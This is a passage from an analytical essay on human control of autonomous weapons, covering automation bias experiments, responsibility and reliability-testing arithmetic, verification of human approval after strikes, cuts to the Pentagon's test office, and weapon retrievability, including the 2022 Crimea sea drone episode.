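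People who work with a faulty machine can also adopt its errors. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help.

### How much of the decision is the operator's

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to quantify the operator's contribution. They use "responsibility" to mean the share of an outcome that the human determines, not blame for it. They apply the model to a weapon that labels each object it detects as a target or a non-target before a person decides whether to attack.

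The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability p multiplied by −log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Let Y be the machine's label and Z the final decision to attack or not. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who has not seen the label. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has. In the model, only the operator can be the source of that remaining uncertainty, so her share of the decision is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

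Human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The operator's share ranges from 0, when she always follows the label and knowing it removes all uncertainty about her decisions, to 1, when her decisions have no connection with the label and knowing it removes none.

To predict the share for a particular design, Douer and Meyer need to know how well the machine and the person can each tell targets from non-targets. They call this ability sensitivity and measure it as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for targets and non-targets. They assume that the operator knows how good the machine is and combines its label with her own observation in the best possible way, so she needs stronger evidence of her own to overrule a better machine.

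*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a laboratory study in which a person with a machine's help identifies defective factory items rather than targets. 40% of the items are defective. The machine, with a sensitivity of 2.3, labels 87% of items correctly, while the person, with a sensitivity of 1, would get about 69% right alone. Under the penalties Douer and Meyer chose for mistakes, an ideal person would overrule the machine in fewer than 2% of cases. The uncertainty about her decision is about 0.98 bits before anyone sees the machine's label and about 0.12 bits afterwards. Her share of responsibility is the ratio of the second figure to the first, or 12%.

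They calculate that the operator's share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and comes close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. These results hold if the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree strongly, the operator's share can rise to between 40% and 50% even when the machine is three times as sensitive, because labels that reflect someone else's priorities are less useful to her. An operator who minds killing civilians much more than the designers did would therefore have more influence.

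The operator can have the same share whether she approves each strike or supervises with a veto, because she makes the final decision in both cases and the model does not include what happens if she answers too late.

A more serious limitation is that the measure captures how much the operator influences decisions, not how good their judgement is. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. One who overruled it once in 1,000 cases would score close to zero, even if that prevented an attack on a school. A low score suggests that review may be a formality, but an operator can score high without catching mistakes.

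Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students and found that the less able ones trusted a good machine too little. Each student judged whether rectangles on a screen came from a "defective" or an "intact" group, with the machine's label shown alongside. Students with a sensitivity of 1 should have left nearly everything to the machine with a sensitivity of 2.3, but their measured share was 46% instead of 12%. Together with the machine they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the machine's own, so they would have done better to copy its label.

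### Experiments with simulated targets

Other experiments have found the reverse. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

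In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before they heard from the robot to 53.8% after it disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed 67.3% of the time and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy fell because most initial answers were right, so a robot that disagreed at random mostly contradicted right answers. Making the robot less humanlike made little difference. People still reversed 65.1% of the time when its advice appeared only in a text box.

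These numbers are alarming, but participants could not check their answers. The symbol had disappeared, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who are unsure of their memory have some reason to defer to an adviser they think is competent. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure. The result applies best to reviewers who have no evidence of their own to weigh against the machine's.

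*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had a few seconds to judge for themselves, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The survey dates from 2022, and far more people have used AI since, so the pattern might be different today.

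Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier trials, in which all the distinguishing features were at least partly visible. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all these trials, including those in which its advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences.

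Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, yet their count is 516. With 236 cadets completing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be only about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets had no reason to reject the advice because it confirmed their correct first answer.

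Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have resisted bad advice because of their training, though they say they cannot prove it. As sensible reviewers should, cadets changed their answers more often for an adviser described as extensively tested than for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two. But people who choose and get into West Point differ from the public in other ways besides training. The cadets answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance.

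Neither group was experienced, and specialists may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the four studies in its collection that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

People may also defer to machines less on moral questions than on judgments about what they have seen. Participants in a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, *Robots in the moral loop*, often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. However, these were participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and people who defer without noticing would not report it.

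### When the machine is better than its reviewer

Most of these experiments count how often people follow bad advice, but it matters just as much to a designer whether the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each combination with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, and expressed the difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

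On average, humans and AI working together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When the human was better than the AI, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a human lowered performance by 0.54. Combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.64 on average, so a study that doesn't report how the AI performed alone can make human review look more useful than it is.

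Two tasks from a study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine, and that people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

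Newer AI systems are much more capable than the ones in these experiments, so if the pattern still holds, human review should make the result worse in more tasks. Weapons are a partial exception, because a machine that outperforms people on a test range may not outperform them in an unfamiliar town against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

The experiments may also underrate what people can learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled results and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but people got no such feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty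 range includes zero. This compares different studies, none of which deliberately varied feedback, so something else may explain the gap.

If Berger and colleagues are right, drone crews would find it hard to learn on the job, since they may never find out who was hit in a strike. They would have to learn in simulators and on ranges, where instructors know the right answer.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

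The two Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units whose established practice favoured the automatic settings.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the battery had received no identification signal from the plane, which the system had mistaken for a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms, and the battery had only indirect contact with its headquarters. The crew had the authority to refuse to fire, but almost no information except the system's own with which to judge whether they should.

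A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This suits a battery under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, more than the number of real missiles. A crew that knew this would have treated each alarm with more suspicion.

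The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to software, displays and training. Telling crews to be more careful would not have given them more time or a second source of information.

### When people overrule the machine in time

The best-known case of a person correctly overruling a military machine involved a nuclear warning system, not a weapon that picks its own targets. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could not have ordered a counterattack, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported the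 warning as genuine.

Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had an independent sensor and a reason from outside the system to doubt it. The airman who steered his weapon away from a Serbian church in 1999 also had new evidence, because his picture cleared just in time. Other cases probably never became public, since an attack that does not happen leaves no wreckage and seldom leads to an inquiry. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such rescues are rare.

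In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, defends human judgement, but his own example is a human mistake. In August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by flagging contradictions between sensors. He still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, because a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he thinks software cannot judge intent. He allows that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude. This division is reasonable, but his story is stronger evidence for giving commanders better aids than for relying on their judgement.

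### Time, screens and tests that improve review

Holbrook and colleagues point to "cognitive forcing", a way to make people think before they accept advice. Designers might make the operator deliberate before she sees the machine's recommendation, or show it only if she asks. This reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the simulated drone task had also chosen an answer before the robot gave its own, and most of them changed it when the robot disagreed. Answering first is of little use if the operator cannot go back and check her answer. A second camera angle, or a recent report of who is living in the building, would probably help her more than another confirmation box.

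Human review takes time, and armed forces are buying AI partly to save time. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, the American system Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The time saved could go to the person who reviews the target, but only if commanders do not use it to attack more targets.

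Review adds safety when the operator has evidence that did not come from the machine, enough skill to interpret it, and time to refuse. Without these, an armed force can satisfy a policy that requires human judgement even if the operator approves everything the machine recommends. Douer and Meyer warn that such an operator may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had no real chance to prevent.

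An armed force can use exercises to test how well an operator catches the machine's errors. Instructors can mix proposals they know to be wrong with right ones, at a realistic rate and over a full shift, and count how many of each she stops. They should also record how the machine performs without her. If she stops hardly any of the wrong proposals, or stops right ones at the same rate, the money spent on her screen and data link has added very little safety.

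## Verifiability before use, after a strike and by outsiders

An exercise that hides wrong proposals among right ones gives an armed force evidence about a weapon and its operator before either is sent to war. Verifiability depends on how much such evidence people can get, and who can get it. Testers and commanders want to know before use whether the weapon will behave as required, and investigators want to know after a strike whether it did. Another government, or the public, may want to confirm either answer without trusting the armed force that gave it. An army could test a drone for years and film all its attacks, and still be unable to convince a rival that a person approved each one.

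A weapon can be reliable without being verifiable, if it works well but nobody has the evidence to show it. Devitt (2021) argues in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suits its surroundings. She compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and waits for a lull, with a novice who wants to hit the bullseye but cannot guide the arrow there. A commander who launches a weapon without good evidence of how it behaves is closer to the novice.

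### The number of trials

Testers cannot watch a weapon in every situation it will meet, so they infer its reliability from a sample of trials. The simplest rule applies when the weapon succeeds in all of them. If its true reliability is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers want a run of successes so long that a weapon with a reliability of only R would probably not achieve it. If they accept a 5% risk that such a weapon passes by luck, their confidence C is 95%, and they need Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

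n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up to a whole number.

| Reliability to be shown | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed without a failure is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a claim of one failure in 1,000 needs ten times as many trials as a claim of one in 100. Showing 98% reliability takes 149 trials without a failure, and even a weapon with a true reliability of 99% has only about a 22% chance of passing. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 236 trials to support the same claim.

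Testing a missile usually destroys it, so 2,995 trials could use up more missiles than an armed force meant to buy. Simulation is far cheaper, and testers can run thousands of simulated flights overnight. But the results are for a simulated weapon, and testers need live tests to find out how well the simulator predicts real flights. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not match how it performs in operations.

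The formula also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If a drone finds its target 299 times in a dry, open landscape, testers have learned very little about how it will do in a snowy town. Similarly, the F-22's computers had worked well until the aircraft crossed the International Date Line.

Learned software makes it harder to predict performance in untested conditions from test results. If a gun works at 10 degrees and at 30, testers can reasonably assume that it will work at 20. They have much weaker grounds for assuming that a network that recognises trucks in sunshine and in rain will recognise one in rain at dusk. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot interpret, among the main difficulties, because nobody knows how they will perform in untested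 scenarios.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing such software in realistic conditions. Testers must keep a set of test data that has no items in common with the developers' data, and must not share it with the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass the test. The set must also include examples unlike the training data, to show how the software performs when conditions change.

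The department also points out that developers who train a model several times on the same data may get a different model each time. A count of successful trials therefore applies to only one version of the software. After an update, testers must either repeat the trials or have good reason to believe the old results still hold. In Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones to get past new jammers, few makers could run 2,995 trials between versions. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the department considered the test procedures for them too immature.

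### Mathematical proof

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the software must or must not do, and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. For a drone, the specification might be that the software never releases a weapon while the drone's recorded position is outside the permitted area. The proof would cover every position and every sequence of commands, including those no tester would think to try. A proof that the F-22's navigation software kept running at every longitude would have had to cover the date line, even if nobody had thought to test it.

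A proof about a weapon's software depends on its specification and assumptions. If an enemy feeds a drone false satellite signals, the drone can attack outside the permitted area while its program obeys the rule against doing so, because the recorded position is wrong. Engineers also need an exact requirement before they can prove that a program meets it, and the Department of Defense's guidebook describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

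Target recognition is especially difficult to verify because nobody can define a hospital exactly in terms of pixel brightness. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of neural networks, for instance that no change below a certain size to a particular image will alter its label. Such a proof does not show that the original label was right or how the network will label a new image.

Legal rules are no easier to specify. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 articles, published from 2013 to 2023, on trust in autonomous weapons and related military systems. It reports that attempts to translate rules of engagement and the law of war into software have mostly failed, and that no practical method exists for imitating the judgement needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. AI models have improved a lot since 2023, but even a model that discusses proportionality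 as well as a military lawyer does would not give engineers the exact specification that a proof requires.

Engineers can prove more about a simple program that surrounds a learned one than about the learned program itself. In runtime assurance, one of the methods in the Pentagon's guidebook, a monitor checks the complex software as it runs and intervenes if the software crosses a set limit. The recogniser might still choose a wrong target inside the permitted area, but the monitor would block an attack outside the area or after the time limit. Area and duration are numbers, so these limits are probably the easiest form of human control to verify, provided the drone can locate itself. Spending on these limits improves both control and verifiability. A limit on the type of target is much harder to verify, because the monitor would have to recognise the target too.

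### How an operator changes the testing

Adding an operator gives testers more conditions to cover. To show 98% reliability in each of six combinations of terrain and weather, a weapon that attacks without an operator's approval must complete 149 trials per combination without a failure, or 894 in total. If an operator must approve each strike, testers should also compare rested crews with tired ones and a clear data link with a poor one. This raises the number of combinations to 24 and the total to 3,576 trials.

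Testers can avoid many of these trials by choosing a set that includes every pair of conditions, instead of running every combination 149 times. But they may then miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a tired crew, a poor picture and fog. People also vary more than copies of the same software do, so one crew's results are weak evidence about another's. The Department of Defense admits in its guidebook that its models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

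The operator can also reduce what testers must prove about the machine. The guidebook explains that a system that acts without human control shifts responsibility for safety from its user to its designers, developers and testers. In a hypothetical case, an armed force will accept no more than one wrong strike for every 1,000 targets the machine proposes. If the machine attacks alone, it must be right 99.9% of the time, which takes 2,995 trials to show.

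If an operator stops nine out of ten wrong proposals, the machine can be allowed to be wrong once in 100 proposals, and testers need only 299 trials of it. They must also test the operator, who has to stop 29 wrong proposals out of 29 to show that she is that reliable. The total is 328 trials, about a ninth of the number needed for the machine alone. The overall confidence is somewhat lower because either result could be a fluke.

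The reduction in testing depends heavily on the operator. If she stops only 60% of wrong proposals, as in the invented example of 1,000 strikes, the machine must be right 99.75% of the time, and testers need 1,197 trials to show it. The calculation also assumes that she catches the errors the machine makes in combat. If fog both confuses the machine and hides the target from her, testing her in clear weather does not show whether she would catch those errors.

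The reduction in trials also does not apply to a weapon that attacks alone after losing its link. Commanders who expect constant jamming would need evidence that the machine is right 99.9% of the time by itself, which would again require 2,995 trials. A weapon that always waits for approval avoids this problem but completes fewer correct strikes when the enemy jams the link.

### Records of a strike

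After an attack, investigators depend on what people or machines recorded. Video, a feature that citizens chose in the Australian budget study, shows what was in the camera's view. Logs can add the weapon's position, its software version, the label the software gave each object, the state of the link and the operator's commands. Together, video and logs might show that the software labelled a bus as a missile launcher and that the operator approved the strike two seconds after the request appeared on her screen. Investigators could then examine both the software and how much time she had to decide.

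They also need a standard for judging what they find. In the "glass box" method, which Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed in 2019 for AI systems in general, people set that standard in advance. In the interpretation stage, they turn a value such as the protection of civilians into requirements specific enough to check. For example, a drone might have to stay at least 500 metres from any school on a list. In the observation stage, they check the system's inputs and outputs against those requirements. They can use the method on a black box because they do not have to understand the software in between.

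*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) applies this framework to autonomous weapons and simulates planning a mission before a flight and evaluating it afterwards. Verdiesen argues that meaningful human control is not enough to minimise unintended consequences, partly because nobody can intervene once an autonomous weapon is on its way. That is not true of all autonomous weapons, since sailors can shut down a ship's gun, but when nobody can recall a weapon, records at least allow people to correct the next mission. The weak point of the glass box is its list of requirements, because a drone can meet all of them and still hit a school that nobody had put on the list.

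Even a complete record may not show whether a correct result came from a sound process. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who is aiming at a building when her data feed reports people walking in front of it. An enemy has forged the feed, but civilians happen to be there. If she holds fire, the log shows an accurate warning and a correct decision, yet the same feed could deceive her the next day. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would also have left a perfect record as long as only the wolves appeared in snow.

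Records also provide little evidence of an operator's attention. A log can prove that she pressed a button, and the time she took can raise doubts, but neither shows what she was thinking. Aerial video may not show who was inside a building. Missed targets are easy to overlook, because a drone that flies past an enemy vehicle without recognising it may log nothing unusual.

A weapon that explodes on its target destroys any log it carries, so investigators have only what it transmitted beforehand. If jamming cuts the data link, the record stops when the operator loses contact, and the missing part may be what investigators most need to see. The data link therefore supports both human control and later investigation, and making it more robust helps with both.

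### Confirming human approval from outside

An outsider can photograph a drone and count its missiles but cannot see whether a person approved a strike, because the same aircraft can attack with or without an operator's command and the explosion looks the same. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that converting a remotely controlled weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban autonomous weapons.

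In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack autonomously. He explains that armed forces would find software inspections much too intrusive, and that a state could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. If a treaty banned all armed drones, inspectors could look for bomb bays and missile fittings, but Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because around 40 countries already have armed drones.

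Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking human control after an attack instead. Whenever an operator ordered an attack, her control station would save the images and data shown to her, a video of her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes identifying her and her commander. Software would then compute a hash of this record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record and that nobody can use to reconstruct it.

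A device with a publicly known design would store the hash and the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a glass box, but it is unrelated to the glass box method that Verdiesen used. A matching device on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and receive the hash over the data link just after the attack. Comparing the two times would show whether the weapon fired before the operator gave her command.

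The state would keep the full records, while inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collected the hashes. Months later, when the records could no longer help an enemy, the organisation would ask for some of them and recompute their hashes. If the new hash matched the old one, nobody had altered the record since the attack.

This would be an achievement, because a state could commit itself to an account of an attack without revealing any of it during the war. Random checks could also find fairly rare violations, by the same arithmetic that applies to trials without a failure. If 1% of a state's records showed an attack without human approval, inspectors who examined 299 records at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such attack.

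But a matching hash cannot prove that the original record was true. A state could film a soldier pressing buttons at a console while a computer chose the targets. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and aim only for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. Their scheme also does not cover weapons that a state hides from the inspectors.

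They expect national intelligence services to notice large secret programmes, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive development and testing. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2013. Developers can do much of the work in simulation, which satellites can't see, and Russia and Ukraine can test new software in battle on drones that look like any others.

Altmann's 2024 version adds signs that might prompt an inspection, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly direct. It also lets the treaty organisation download the hashes remotely. For weapons that destroy themselves in an attack, he suggests sending their data to the control station beforehand and computing both hashes there. Inspectors would then have no separate device on the weapon to examine, and the control station belongs to the state they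 are checking. The gap is serious because small drones that blow themselves up carry out many of the attacks in Ukraine.

If a drone finishes its attack after losing the link, the record might prove that a person approved a target, but not that the drone hit the same one.

Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. That is plausible for a large drone with a permanent control station, but less so for a cheap drone that makes a single flight. He acknowledges that researchers still have to study how states might cheat, write rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and develop and test the devices. His title therefore claims more than his evidence supports. Verification after a strike is a promising design, but no working system exists yet.

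The scheme works best when a person must approve each strike, because approval is a command that a device can record. When an operator only supervises and can veto strikes, one who watches closely and decides not to intervene leaves almost the same log as one who is asleep. Gubrud and Altmann therefore want records to show that a person was "in the loop", with an exemption for defences against incoming missiles when there is no time for a human decision. States that accepted this rule would make their strikes easier to verify, but they would have to rely on the form of control that jamming disrupts most.

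Limits set in advance might offer a compromise. Before launch, an armed force could hash the permitted targets, area and duration, and give the hash to a trusted third party. If something went wrong, it could then prove that it had set these limits before launch, even if the weapon had lost its communications link. Outsiders would still need other evidence that the weapon had stayed within the limits.

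Some arms agreements work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although the bans contain no compliance measures. But those weapons would have done little to win a war. A state that feared losing to an enemy's secret autonomous weapons would have a stronger reason to keep some of its own, which is why Altmann considers verification crucial.

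### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Without a treaty, each country relies on its own institutions to do the checking. In 1983 the US Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office that judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. It answers to both the defence secretary and Congress, and it wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also requires realistic testing, but someone needs the time and skill to judge whether the tests were good enough.

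On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and end its contractor support. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

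The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. A defence official put the previous staff at 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 in its tables. Senator Warren's office (2026) released a critical letter to Hegseth in August that cites a total of 126 from the same audit. The figures may differ partly because some count authorised posts and others count people employed. On any of these figures, the office lost well over half of its civilian posts.

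It has since regained some of them, and GAO's tables show 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The recovery is uneven: the team that assesses cyber security had nine of its former ten posts, while the land warfare team had five of its former 19. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that staff told GAO they now had more programmes to cover, often outside their own field, and pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. That expertise matters for assessing any weapon whose data link an enemy will try to jam.

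The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain all of the fall, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office's limited oversight of a faster route for developing and buying weapons is more worrying. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route, and its staff warned that the armed services could use the route to avoid tests the law requires.

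GAO concluded that the smaller workforce had increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It reported no case of this, but that is only mildly reassuring because fewer people are looking for such cases. Its published figures also do not separate autonomous weapons from others.

Hegseth defended a faster and riskier approach to buying weapons in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, because troops are in danger while they wait years for a thoroughly tested drone. But if testers find fewer faults, troops may discover the rest in combat. Hegseth gave speed and savings as his reasons for the cuts, so verification lost money and staff here for reasons other than a trade-off with human control.

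By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, replied that Congress had always intended the office to publish unclassified reports, and asked Hegseth to restore them. The watchdog group POGO has put an archive of the old reports online.

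The official's concern is reasonable, although hiding reports that were public for years does little to keep them from a foreign government that has already copied them. Future reports are a harder problem, because a test report that describes a weapon's faults can help an enemy until someone fixes the faults or the weapon leaves service. The record of a strike soon loses its military value, so Altmann's scheme allows its release after some months.

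## Retrievability: recovering a system or making it harmless

An enemy who captures a weapon intact can learn more from it than from a published test report. Armed forces therefore want weapons to be retrievable, which means being able to recover them or, failing that, to leave nothing useful or dangerous behind.

A system may return by itself at the end of its mission, or earlier if an operator recalls it or its software turns it back when the data link fails. If it breaks down, a crew may be able to fetch it. If nobody can reach it, it may still self-destruct or self-deactivate. A weapon that self-deactivates stops working permanently because a vital part, such as the battery, runs out, but it still contains its explosive, so somebody has to collect it.

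Retrieving a system saves money, keeps its technology from an enemy and prevents civilians from finding live explosives years later. *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) reports that Australians in the budget study worried about both cost and capture.

The saving depends on how often a system survives. If a drone has a chance p of returning from each flight, it makes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p) flights before its owner loses it. Suppose a reusable drone costs $50,000 and a one-way drone that does the same job costs $10,000. If the reusable drone returns 90% of the time, it makes ten flights at $5,000 each. If it returns half the time, it makes two flights at $25,000 each, and the one-way drone is much cheaper. The two cost the same per flight at a return rate of 80%. The prices are invented and the calculation leaves out fuel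 and repairs, but it shows why an army that expects heavy losses may not pay for drones that can return.

The return journey also uses energy. A drone that can fly 100 kilometres on one charge can reach a target 100 kilometres away, but only 50 kilometres away if it has to return. This reduces the area it can cover to a quarter. A bigger battery restores some of the range, but its added weight leaves less capacity for sensors or explosive.

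### Approval and recall over the same link

Human control makes retrieval more important, because every strike an operator refuses leaves a loaded weapon that must be recovered or made harmless. In the invented example of 1,000 strikes, weapons that needed no approval carried out all 1,000. When an operator had to approve each strike, about 798 weapons attacked and 202 did not. She had refused about 52 of the 202 strikes. The other 150 weapons had lost their link, so she could neither approve their strikes nor recall them.

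Recall by radio needs the same link as approval and veto, so if the link fails, the operator loses all three. A function that works without the link avoids this problem. Suppose each weapon turns for home when it loses contact and gets there 90% of the time. Of the 150 weapons, 15 would come down somewhere else. If each also has a self-deactivation device that works 90% of the time, one or two would still be live. This assumes that the two functions fail independently, but a crash could damage both.

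Self-deactivation requires no operator or communications link, but that also means nobody can adjust it after launch. The device may disable a working weapon too early or leave it dangerous for longer by acting too late. Self-destruction also destroys the log that investigators would want, whereas a weapon that returns still has its full log.

A weapon that loses contact can attack, return or make itself harmless. People have to choose between these responses before launch, and their choice limits what the weapon can do.

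### Ukrainian sea drones near Crimea in 2022

On the night of 16–17 September 2022, Ukraine sent crewless boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Operators steered them through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Members of the team described the night in Ukrainska Pravda's *Sea drones, Elon Musk, and high-precision missiles* (2024). Five boats, each carrying 108 kilograms of TNT, were approaching the port when the connection failed, about 70 kilometres from the frigate Admiral Makarov. The team tried to bring them back, but only two returned.

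People still dispute why the link failed. In an excerpt from his biography of Musk, published in September 2023, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on. Isaacson issued a correction on 8 September, quoted in Snopes (2023), saying that the Ukrainians thought coverage reached Crimea, but it did not. In a comment quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, Isaacson explained that he had mistakenly believed Musk made the decision that night, when Musk was following an earlier policy.

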